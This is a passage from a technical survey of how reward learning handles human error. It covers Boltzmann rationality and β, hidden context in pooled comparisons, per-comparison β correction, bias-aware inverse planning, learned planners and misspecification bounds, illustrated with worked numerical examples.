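*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) addresses part of this problem by letting β depend on the situation, so a person can be careful at a junction and careless on a straight road. In any given situation, though, a positive β still makes the best option the most likely choice, so the model cannot describe a situation in which the most common choice is a mistake.

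Another weakness of the usual Boltzmann model is that it treats each mistake as independent of the last. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A for four days. If the reward is known and favours B, the model still predicts B on the fifth day with the same confidence as on the first, because it treats the four walks along A as separate mistakes.

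Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the Boltzmann rule to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β·J(π))

Here J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π. In the model, better policies are more probable, but each person keeps to one policy. Each observed action shifts the probabilities towards policies that would have produced it, so after four days the model predicts route A.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the new model on records of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate other human players, although the only human data it had seen was the player's earlier moves in the same game, which lasted about three minutes. However, most of the recorded actions were standing still, and in an appendix that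 leaves those out, the ordinary model did better, though still worse than the other two.

The reward was known in these tests, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave reward learning to future work. A simple calculation shows what their model might change when the reward has to be learned. Suppose the learner starts with even odds on whether A or B is better, the better route is worth 1 more, and β is 1. If the walker chooses independently each day, each choice of A multiplies the odds that A is better by about 2.7, so four days give odds of about 55 to one. If the walker chose once, with the reliability of a single choice, and then followed that route out of habit, all four days together give odds of only 2.7 to one, which still favour A. Laidlaw and Dragan's model, like the ordinary Boltzmann model, assumes that people are probably close to optimal, so it can give a repeated mistake less weight without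 identifying it as a mistake.

### Raters who differ for a reason

When developers pool comparisons from many people, the model may also treat real differences between them as noise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It gives the example of a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college.

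Suppose 80% of users are wealthy and each lose 1 by having to read about the grant, while the other 20% are low-income students who each gain 10. The average value of including the information is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including it is better on average. But 80% of the comparisons go against it, so a Bradley-Terry model scores it ln(80/20), or about 1.39, below leaving it out. The model treats the low-income students' choices as random mistakes by raters who share everyone else's preferences.

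Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. This ranking agrees with average value if the hidden differences add the same kind of independent noise to every option. Income doesn't meet this condition, because it matters a great deal for the grant and little for most other advice. They also proved that no method can always recover the average values from pooled comparisons alone, however many there are. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) includes a case in which the pooled comparisons look like complete indifference even though one answer has the highest average reward.

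Nobody in the grant example makes a mistake, but the hidden difference could also be knowledge. If the 30 raters who preferred the right answer had looked up the fact, their disagreement with the other 70 would not be random noise. Fitting a low β would treat the whole group as unreliable, even though those 30 were the ones to trust.

### Setting β for every comparison

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

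β = σ(k·(θ − D))

where σ is the logistic function from the 70-to-30 calculation, θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls. In their main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. A choice with D = 0.3 therefore got a β of about 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 got a β of about 0.05, which almost removed it from the training.

One of their examples is the Linda problem, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose three raters make this mistake and one does not. With β fixed at 1, the reward model scores the wrong answer ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the correct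 one. If the judge's scores give the three biased votes a β of 0.05 each and the correct vote a β of 0.95, the correct answer scores about 2.5 higher than the wrong one.

The main experiment used a set of about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to two answers, one correct and one biased, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times for every time they labelled the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels, and then trained a language model on that reward. With the adjusted β, the language model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time. With β fixed at any of four values, or set at random, it did so only about 1.8% of the time. The same language model without this training scored 42.4%, and tossing a coin would score about 50%. They also varied the share of biased labels:

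| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, β set per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The calculation for a single β predicts the fixed-β results. When the labels are evenly split, the model learns nothing about which answer is better, and when most are biased, it learns the bias almost perfectly.

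A further test on a smaller set of 205 questions shows why the judge has to take the rater's choice into account. When β depended only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as the 9.9% with a fixed β. When β depended on the chosen answer, accuracy was 54.6%. A low β for the whole question reduces the weight of correct and biased votes equally, so the majority still determines the result.

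The correction therefore comes from the judge, which supplies outside knowledge of what counts as an error. Horter and colleagues stress that they did not train the judge on correct answers, but for the main experiment they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases on which its verdicts were systematically backwards, and reversed those verdicts. They also chose k and θ by how well the resulting model separated correct from biased answers on validation data. After calibration, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs.

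The trained model improved more on biases that the judge detected more accurately, with a correlation of 0.84 across the 29 biases. It improved by more than 80 percentage points on each of the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point on the four where the judge was close to guessing. Horter and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that a useless judge did no further damage. With a fixed β, however, accuracy was already 1.8%, so it could hardly have fallen.

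The labels were also constructed rather than collected from raters, and every pair contained one answer known to be right and one known to show a particular bias. In real comparisons, a rater may prefer the wrong answer because it is clearer, kinder or better organised, and a judge would have to separate these reasons from the bias. The method also lets a language model overrule people, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. Their experiment shows that β can be used to apply a correction to the reward if something else supplies that correction, but not that a judge can find the errors in ordinary preference data.

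### What an auditor can read from the fit

A single fitted β is weak evidence of how reliable people are, because the predictions depend only on β multiplied by the reward gap. An auditor can learn more by comparing βs measured on the same scale, ideally on tasks where the right choices are known. A much lower β for demonstrations than for comparisons suggests that the controls are hard to use or that demonstrators cannot plan far ahead. If β varies a lot between tasks where the right choices are known, the errors are probably not random, as with Ghosal's optimistic demonstrators.

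If people's mistakes are random, there should be no pattern in the residuals, the differences between what the model predicts and what people chose. If the same raters keep disagreeing with the model on the same kind of question, the auditor should find out what those raters have in common before calling them unreliable.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a related check. Their model learns a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. They then calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers, with the rest coming from hidden context. On a dataset where some labels recorded which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop shows that the combined labels mixed different standards. Since even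 labels with a single stated standard gave 0.77, an auditor can't treat any particular value of r² as proof of hidden context and needs a comparable dataset to judge it against.

Neither check will find an error that nearly all raters share. The reward model fits such an error as closely as it fitted the 70-to-30 split, leaving no residual. If all 100 raters had chosen the wrong answer, there would be no disagreement to examine, and the raters would look perfectly reliable.

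In one case Ghosal simulated, demonstrators cared about almost nothing beyond the next step. The Boltzmann model seemed to fit well, matching their behaviour closely with a β that hardly varied between rewards. The learner still inferred the reward less well than the oracle did, because almost every candidate reward explained the behaviour equally well.

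## Modelling particular biases, and learning them from data

With a low β, a learner gives less weight to a mistaken choice but still treats it as evidence for the wrong reward. To interpret the choice correctly, the learner needs a planner that makes the same mistake as the person. Some researchers build one by hand from a bias that psychologists have already described, such as giving in to nearby temptations. Others train a neural network to learn from examples how a demonstrator plans. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to both approaches, so each still needs an assumption about people that cannot come from the data.

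### Alice's lunch, with her planner unknown

Evans and colleagues gave their learner a model of Alice's flaw. She values a reward d minutes away at 1/(1 + k·d) of its full value, where k measures how short-sighted she is (the earlier calculation set k to 1). People who discount this way change their minds as time passes. They take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

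Alice is naive about this. When she plans her walk, she expects to still prefer the cafe when she reaches the doughnut shop. A sophisticated walker with the same tastes knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If every route passed the shop, she would plan to get doughnuts from the start, unless she liked the cafe enough to walk past them.

The learner isn't told which kind of walker a walk came from, so it assigns a probability to every combination of a reward function, beliefs about which shops are open, a type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), a value of k and a value of β. It starts with all values within fixed ranges equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to compute each combination's probability given the walk. The choice of candidates is where the normative assumption enters, because they include people who give in to temptation but nobody who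 seeks out what they dislike.

On the map that Evans and colleagues used, the doughnut chain has a second branch slightly nearer to Alice's door. Suppose it is four and a half minutes away, and doughnuts are worth 6. If Alice is naive and k is 1, she sets off for the cafe only if its value C satisfies C/9 > 6/5.5, which means C is above 9.8. She gives in at the other branch, on the way to the cafe, only if C/4 < 6, which means C is below 24. The observer can conclude that she values the cafe more than the doughnuts she ate. If k is 0.1, C must be between about 7.4 and 7.8, and if k is 0, no value of C explains the walk. Because the possible values of C depend on k, the observer has to infer the reward and the bias together.

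Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people first saw two walks suggesting that the walker liked the cafe, and then rated explanations of either Alice's walk or the sophisticated detour. They found temptation, or the wish to avoid it, the most plausible explanation. In another experiment, 71 people saw only a single walk and wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested a false belief, such as Alice not knowing about the nearer branch, or a simple preference for the other branch. The model gave its highest scores to the same three explanations as people did, and it also scored temptation below the other two, because temptation explains the walk only if the rewards fall within a narrow range.

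In a third experiment, the walker ate doughnuts at two lunches and took the detour to the cafe for a third. A learner that ignores temptation would infer that the walker prefers doughnuts and treat the cafe lunch as noise. The model assigned a 59% probability to a preference for the cafe, and 54% of the 50 human judges agreed. With a margin of seven percentage points, that 54% may not be a majority. The result suggests that people don't just count choices. It cannot show that the model is right about preferences, because the walker was invented and the model was compared only with people's opinions. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

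### Wrong beliefs about how a machine moves

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, study people who misunderstand the device they are controlling. They assume these people choose nearly the best action for the world they believe they are in. For example, a pilot who thinks gravity is weaker than it is will fire the engine too late, at a time that would be right if the belief were true.

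Reddy and colleagues reverse standard IRL, which takes the workings of the world as known and searches for the reward. They give people tasks with known rewards and search for the beliefs about how the world works that make people's actions most probable. They assume that people follow the Boltzmann rule but value each action by the effects they believe it will have.

One known task is not enough to identify a user's beliefs about the controls, because the belief that every button leads straight to the target would explain any sequence of button presses. With many targets, the same beliefs have to explain many different routes. In a simulated 7-by-7 grid, a user had the controls mixed up, so that pressing "left" might move them down. The method recovered the mix-up more accurately as the number of known targets grew, but recovery was harder when the mix-up differed from square to square.

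Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each player made five recorded attempts at each of nine landing sites. The beliefs that best explained their play were that the game was slower and its forces weaker than they really were. Reddy and colleagues used those beliefs in a program that helped the players. At each moment, it computed where the player expected a button to take the craft, then chose the control that would take it there in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the craft carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

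The better landings are only indirect evidence that the players held these beliefs. Players who knew how fast the craft fell but could not react in time might produce similar records. Reddy and colleagues accept that people may understand the real physics and still plan with a simplified version. The program can help in either case. An auditor still needs to know the cause, because explaining the physics would correct a false belief but do little for slow reactions.

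The reward-learning experiments were all in simulation. Standard IRL, which assumed that the user understood the controls, failed to learn the reward. When the learner first estimated the user's beliefs about the controls on known tasks, it recovered the reward accurately. Learning beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

### Drivers who overlook the ice

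Someone can also know that ice is slippery but fail to notice a patch of it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates drivers who plan as if only some of the objects on the road were there. Each driver has a bias towards noticing or ignoring ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The learner is given the reward and has to infer the biases from 125 drives.

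It recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but the bias about parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that these drivers usually take parked cars into account whatever their bias. A dangerous bias may therefore be hard to detect from ordinary driving, because it rarely changes what the driver does.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether standard IRL could explain a driver who tends to overlook ice. They let it adjust β, the rate of random moves, the discount rate and a bonus for driving on ice between cones. Even the best fit was poor. The real driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed one, mostly avoided the other, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. An auditor can take such a misfit as a warning that no reward of the permitted form explains the behaviour. A more flexible reward function could hide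 the problem, since a learner that can give every action its own reward can fit almost any behaviour.

### When a biased person reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person can reveal more about their reward than a rational one, provided the learner models the bias correctly. In one of their examples, a walker on a grid can reach a reward of 4 far away or a nearby reward worth either 0 or 1, and the learner must infer the nearby reward's value. A rational walker goes to the far reward in both cases, so its path gives no information about the nearby one. A short-sighted walker cannot see the far reward and goes to the nearby one only if it is worth 1, so the learner can infer its value from a single walk.

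Now suppose the nearby reward is equally likely to be worth 0, 1 or 4, and is really worth 1. The short-sighted walker takes it. A learner that models the short sight rules out 0, and its probability for the true value rises from 33% to 50%. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 calculates that someone would take the nearby reward half the time if it were worth 4, but only about 5% of the time if it were worth 1. Its probability for the true value falls from 33% to 8%, so observing the walker makes its estimate worse. With β = 10, the value Chan and colleagues used, the learner would give the true value a probability close to zero.

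Their experiments were more systematic, altering one part at a time of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Changing the discount gives a short-sighted person, and changing the probabilities of outcomes gives an optimist. They then simulated these people in small random worlds with 10 situations and 64 possible reward functions. For every kind of bias except one based on loss aversion, some strength of the bias revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did, given enough data and a correct model. But when the learner treated a biased person as merely noisy, it could again end up further from the truth than it started.

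In a simulated driving task, the learner had to infer which of four weights a driver gave to keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic much the same way whatever the weight, so watching them revealed almost nothing about it. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, which revealed about half of the information needed to identify the weight.

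The learner may not need the exact bias. In many of the simulations, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, or the wrong variety of short-sightedness, still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. But these are average results from small artificial worlds, and they don't rule out a slightly wrong model doing very badly in the worst case. Chan and colleagues say a learner still needs a precise model to gain from a person's irrationality. They used simulated people because nobody knows the true rewards of real people, and asking them would require assumptions about how biases affect their answers.

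Simply reducing the weight of suspect choices gives up this extra information. Horter and colleagues mention doctors who fix on an early diagnosis. A doctor who sees asthma on a patient's chart may discount later signs of heart failure. Their method would lower β for that judgement and so learn little from it. A model of the bias could learn something, for instance from how strong the later signs had to be before the doctor changed the diagnosis. But someone would first have to measure how strongly doctors hold on to early diagnoses.

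### Demonstrators who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of a film service whose user tries several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. Suppose the user samples thrillers and comedies equally for 20 films and then chooses thrillers 80% of the time. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 would choose thrillers at that rate if they were worth ln 4, or 1.39, more than comedies. After 100 films, 74 have been thrillers, and a learner that pools all the choices estimates this difference as ln(74/26), or 1.05. After 1,000 films the estimate is 1.35, because the early experiments make up a smaller share of the choices.

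The paper's error bound for such pooled estimates is looser when the person rarely picks some options, because those few choices give little evidence. The bound also assumes that the person's own estimate of the reward approaches the true reward. A viewer who never watches documentaries because they wrongly believe all of them are dull violates that assumption, and more viewing data will not correct the learned reward.

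A learner that assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks over time can do almost as well as the person by copying their latest choice. But someone who always picks thrillers may dislike everything else or may value all films equally, and their choices don't show which. Like Chan's rational walker, a person who has stopped making mistakes no longer reveals how they rank the alternatives.

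### Learning the planner itself

All these methods depend on someone knowing which bias to look for. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because the student underestimated the work. A learner that looks for short-sightedness rather than this error might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant built on that reward might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

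Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This still allows a planner that seeks the worst outcome to be paired with a reversed reward, so they needed a further assumption. They tried assuming that the learner knows the demonstrator's reward on some tasks and, separately, that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

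In both cases the planner is a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates a standard planning method. It takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Because the network is differentiable, the learner can adjust either the planner or the rewards to match the demonstrations while holding the other fixed.

Algorithm 1 trains the planner on the tasks where the reward is known, then freezes the planner and infers the rewards for the other tasks. Algorithm 2, which has no known rewards, first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent and uses the planner to make a first estimate of the rewards. It then adjusts the planner and rewards together to fit the real demonstrations, so that the planner moves away from optimal behaviour only as needed.

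The tests used random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or penalised squares. The 12 simulated demonstrators were an optimal one, naive and sophisticated discounters, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, and a version of each with Boltzmann noise. Every method received 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one grid. Algorithm 1 also received the rewards for 7,000 of these grids and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The score was the true reward earned by an agent that planned perfectly for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

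The table keeps the paper's column names. The overall averages come from the paper's appendix, and the other two columns are separate averages of the appendix's results for the six demonstrators without noise and the six with noise.

| Column in the paper | Assumption or method | Without noise | With noise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Network trained to imitate an optimal agent | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
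| Boltzmann | Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann agent | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 | Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Joint w/ init | Starts near optimal, then adjusts planner and rewards together | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Coord w/ init | Starts near optimal, then adjusts planner and rewards in turn | 84.2% | 85.8% | 85.0% |
| VI | Near-optimality assumed, with an exact planning calculation | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

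The paper is inconsistent about which column is Algorithm 2. Its description of the algorithm matches "Joint w/ init", which scored 88.5% with the optimal demonstrator. But the text gives Algorithm 2's score with that demonstrator as 86.2%, which is the score for "Coord w/ init".

Overall, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions, but much of its advantage over assuming optimality came from handling noise. Against the six demonstrators without noise, five of them biased, Algorithm 1 did no better than the network that assumed optimality. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator who still reaches the best square reveals where it is, and an agent that knows this can go there. Algorithm 1's clearest success with bias was on the two noisy discounters, where it scored above 98%, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% for the Boltzmann assumption.

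Using the network also lowered the score. With the optimal demonstrator, the exact calculation scored 98.1% and Algorithm 1 scored 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the gain from learning the bias, and that a practical system would need to combine learning with knowledge of human biases. With better neural planners than those of 2019, the gain could outweigh the loss.

### Good predictions from a useless reward

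Shah and colleagues also trained the planner and rewards together without starting near optimal, a variant they call "Joint w/o init". They then measured how well each method predicted a demonstrator's moves in new grids, where the rewards stayed the same but the walls had moved. For the optimal demonstrator, the method that predicted best recovered almost none of the reward:

| Column in the paper | Moves predicted correctly | Reward obtained |
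|---|---|---|
| Joint w/o init | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Joint w/ init | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Algorithm 1 | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| VI | 25.7% | 98.1% |

"Joint w/o init" was the best predictor for all 12 demonstrators, and it obtained 2.6% of the reward for each. That would make sense if the network had learned to predict moves from the map alone, ignoring the reward. A planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof similarly returns the same policy whatever the reward.

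Shah and colleagues caution that high accuracy is hard to reach because a square often has several equally good moves. A method with the right reward may choose a different best move from the demonstrator and be marked wrong. These ties could explain some of the exact planner's low accuracy, but not why the most accurate method learned a nearly worthless reward. An auditor who chose among these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the worst reward in the table.

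### Measuring errors on tasks with a known goal

An auditor can measure a person's errors separately from their preferences by using tasks whose goal is already known. Reddy's landing sites and the assigned tile values that Ghosal and colleagues used to measure β both served this purpose. The auditor may not need to name the error. *GRAIL* (2026) learns an agent's habits by imitating its demonstrations. It was tested with two possible goals, on agents that favoured certain routes over others that were equally short. It identified the goal perfectly from 20–40% of the behaviour, while a method based on ordinary reinforcement learning did not.

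The same idea works for raters. Suppose an auditor gives raters pairs of answers to questions with known answers, where one answer is confident and the other hesitant. When the confident answer is wrong, 70% of raters still choose it. When it is right, 90% do. In Xing's terms, the log-odds of choosing the confident answer combine a default pull d with the raters' response q to correctness. The two results give

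d − q = ln(70/30) = 0.85 and d + q = ln(90/10) = 2.20

so d is about 1.52 and q about 0.67. Raters do respond to correctness, but confidence moves them more than twice as much. On a new question, the auditor can subtract 1.52 from the log-odds before interpreting the vote. A 70% majority for the confident answer then counts as evidence for the hesitant one, and the confident answer needs more than about 82% of the votes to come out ahead. No single β could make this correction.

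The correction is valid only if people make the same kinds of errors on the new task. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption very strong, because people probably have different biases in different areas. A rater who is not swayed by a confident tone on geography questions may be swayed by it on medical ones. People may also plan less carefully for an assigned goal than for one of their own.

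An auditor can partly test whether raters' errors carry over between tasks by measuring them on some tasks with known answers and using the results to predict errors on others that differ in subject or difficulty. If errors on geography questions do not predict errors on medical questions with known answers, the auditor should not use them to correct votes on medical questions whose answers are unknown. Even if they do, raters may make different mistakes on questions that nobody can check, which this test cannot cover.

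## How far a wrong model of the human distorts the reward

Every way of allowing for human error relies on a model of how people choose, and no such model is exactly right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a mostly accurate model is enough to learn a mostly accurate reward, or whether a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward. If the error in the reward stays proportional to the error in the model, each improvement to the model makes the learned reward safer. Otherwise, an auditor can't trust a reward just because the model behind it is nearly right.

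### A tiny error can ruin the inference

Hong and colleagues compare the learner's model of a person with the person's behaviour using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly the model's probabilities predict the person's choices. If a person takes an option 70% of the time and the model predicts 60%, the divergence is 0.7·ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3·ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.02. Their worst-case measure is the largest divergence over all situations and all possible rewards, while their average measure covers only the true reward and the situations the person visits. They describe a reward by its parameters, such as the value of reaching a goal, and measure the reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

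Their Theorem 2 shows that the reward error can be large even when the worst-case divergence is small. For any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations, and any limit on the worst-case divergence, however small, some possible demonstrator stays within that limit while the squared reward error is more than half the largest possible. The demonstrations need not be unusual, because each recorded action is the most likely one for that demonstrator.

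In their example, a person picks a point on a line from 0 to 1. Low points have higher reward when a parameter θ is near 0, and high points do when it is near 1. The learner assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, which is correct except that when θ is below 0.001, the person favours one tiny spot near 1 a billion times more than that model predicts. The learner sees a single choice, on that spot, and infers that θ is near 1 when it is near 0. If the spot is just under two trillionths of the line wide, the person lands on it about once in a thousand choices, and the divergence is again about 0.02. Narrowing the spot further makes the divergence arbitrarily small.

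Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the recorded action while choices very close to it stay rare. More data would also help, since about 999 out of a thousand choices would follow the ordinary rule and point to a low θ.

### When the damage stays in proportion

Theorem 3 is the good news. It averages over the datasets a person might produce, and limits the reward error to

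E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c)·D

Here θ* stands for the true parameters, θ̃ for the inferred ones and D for the average divergence. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the parameters, to bend downwards everywhere by at least c. With c = 0.5 and D = 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.08.

With plenty of data, the learner's model at the true reward falls short of a perfect fit by D, so the best-fitting reward can fit better than the true one by at most D. Under strong log-concavity, if the true reward is at distance x from the best-fitting one, it must fit worse by at least (c/2)·x². So (c/2)·x² is at most D.

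The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because a squared error of 0.08 is an error of about 0.28, which is large for a parameter that runs from 0 to 1. To bring the error down to 0.1, the divergence would have to fall to 0.0025. The value of c can also be far below 0.5. When a rater with β = 1 compares two answers and the parameter is the reward gap between them, c is at most 0.25. If gaps as large as 5 are possible, c drops to about 0.0066, because at that gap the rater almost always picks the better answer, and such consistent choices reveal little about how much better it is. A divergence of 0.02 then allows a squared error of about 6.

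In Hong and colleagues' intuitive reading, the condition means that if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. They also found a simple exception, a three-by-three grid where moving up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They apply the theorem to two biases, short-sightedness and false beliefs about what actions do. For short-sightedness, the divergence is at most

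2·|A|·R_max·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and the discount rates γ* and γ̃ are the fractions of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay, for the person and in the learner's model. The divergence therefore grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount rate. As a number, though, the limit can be useless. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and rates of 0.98 and 0.97, it is 500.

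### Tests with simulated and real players

The experiments were more reassuring than the formula. In three small grids, a simulated person could head past lava for a distant goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1, and 30% of moves went astray. The learner had to infer the goal's value. Some simulated people underestimated how often moves go astray and took risks to reach the goal. Others were short-sighted and preferred the waypoint. The learner assumed they had neither bias. As the biases grew, the reward error grew at most linearly with the divergence. The same held in Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated players who misjudged the thrusters or had not finished learning the game.

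Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, pooled the recordings and trained one policy to imitate them. The policy tended to crash before it had moved far enough sideways, as if the players had not allowed for gravity. The researchers then treated this policy as the "true human". The learner's model of the human started as near-optimal play, and the reward error shrank as the researchers mixed in more of the imitation policy.

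This was an easy test. Each step brought the model of the human directly closer to the true one, whereas real research may improve the description of one bias but not another. Because the recordings were pooled, the learner never had to model any one person's habits. The unknown reward was a single number in every experiment, so there were few ways to get it wrong.

### Which errors do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the model of the person are harmless. Let R* be the true reward, g the person's actual planner and f the planner that the learner assumes. The learner sees the behaviour g(R*) and settles on a reward R that would produce the same behaviour under f, so that f(R) = g(R*). The planner f is robust to g if, whatever R* is, every reward the learner could settle on is equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate also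 require that the learner would find an equivalent reward if f were correct, and that f can produce any behaviour that g can. They count two rewards as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, under a stricter standard, if they rank all policies in the same order.

Under the looser standard, the Boltzmann model is robust to any pattern of choice probabilities in which the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The guarantee fails if the most common choice is not the best one, as with the 70 raters who preferred the wrong answer.

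By the stricter standard, the only harmless error in the Boltzmann model is a wrong β. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour has no harmless errors by either standard.

None of the usual models of the human is robust to a wrong discount rate or to wrong assumptions about what the person's actions lead to. Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly right values would still give a nearly right reward, but they couldn't check this because their method only classified two rewards as equivalent or not.

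### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Judging whether a reward is nearly right requires a measure of distance, but the numerical difference between two rewards is misleading. Suppose three desserts are worth 2, 1 and 0. Values of 20, 10 and 0 represent the same preferences but are far from the original numbers. Values of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 also represent those preferences, yet they are very close to 0, 0.01 and 0.02, which represent the opposite preferences.

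Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use a measure called STARC, which Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023. To compare two rewards, STARC removes from each whatever cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as a constant added to every option. It then scales what remains to length 1 and takes half the distance between the results. For the desserts, subtracting the average from 2, 1 and 0 leaves 1, 0 and −1, and dividing by √2 scales this to length 1. A learned reward that swaps the best two desserts has values of 1, 2 and 0, which become 0, 1 and −1, also divided by √2. Half the distance between the two scaled rewards is 0.5.

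A STARC distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that rates all policies equally is 0.5 away from any reward that doesn't. A small distance also guarantees low regret, meaning that switching to a policy with a higher learned reward cannot reduce the true reward by much.

EPIC, an older measure that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021, was still the most widely used in 2024. Skalse and Abate reject it for this purpose because two rewards can have an EPIC distance of almost 1 even when they give every action the same expected value, so that no behaviour in that environment could distinguish them.

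Both measures need the true reward for comparison, so an auditor can't use them to measure directly how wrong a learned reward is. The auditor can instead fit the reward twice, under different assumptions about people, and compare the results. If the two rewards are 0.4 apart by STARC, at least one must be 0.2 or more from the true reward, because the distance between them can't exceed the sum of their distances from it. Even if the two rewards are close together, both may contain the same mistake.

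### Nearly right is not always good enough

Skalse and Abate used STARC to test their earlier presumption and proved that it does not hold in general. For the usual models, if the learner's discount rate differs at all from the person's, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible in any environment where actions matter.

A numerical version of their example shows why. A walker can go straight to the station, which is worth 1, or go through the park, where each of the two legs is worth 0. The walker's discount rate is 0.90, but the learner assumes 0.91. From how often the walker goes straight, the learner works out that this route is better by 1 and looks for values that produce that difference. The true values do, but so do 182 for the leg to the park and −200 for the leg from there to the station, because 182 − 0.91 × 200 = 0. But at the walker's own rate, the second leg counts for only −180,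 so the detour is worth 2, and a machine that pursued these values at that rate would go through the park. If the learner assumed 0.901 instead, values of 1,802 and −2,000 would have the same effect.

False beliefs about what actions do can be just as damaging. Adapting another of their examples, suppose an operator believes that a robot steered right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. She loses 1 if it moves straight right and gains 2 if it moves diagonally, so she expects an average gain of 1 and steers right. But the robot goes exactly where she steers it. A learner that assumes she knows this infers that she likes the robot to move right, although she loses 1 on every such move.

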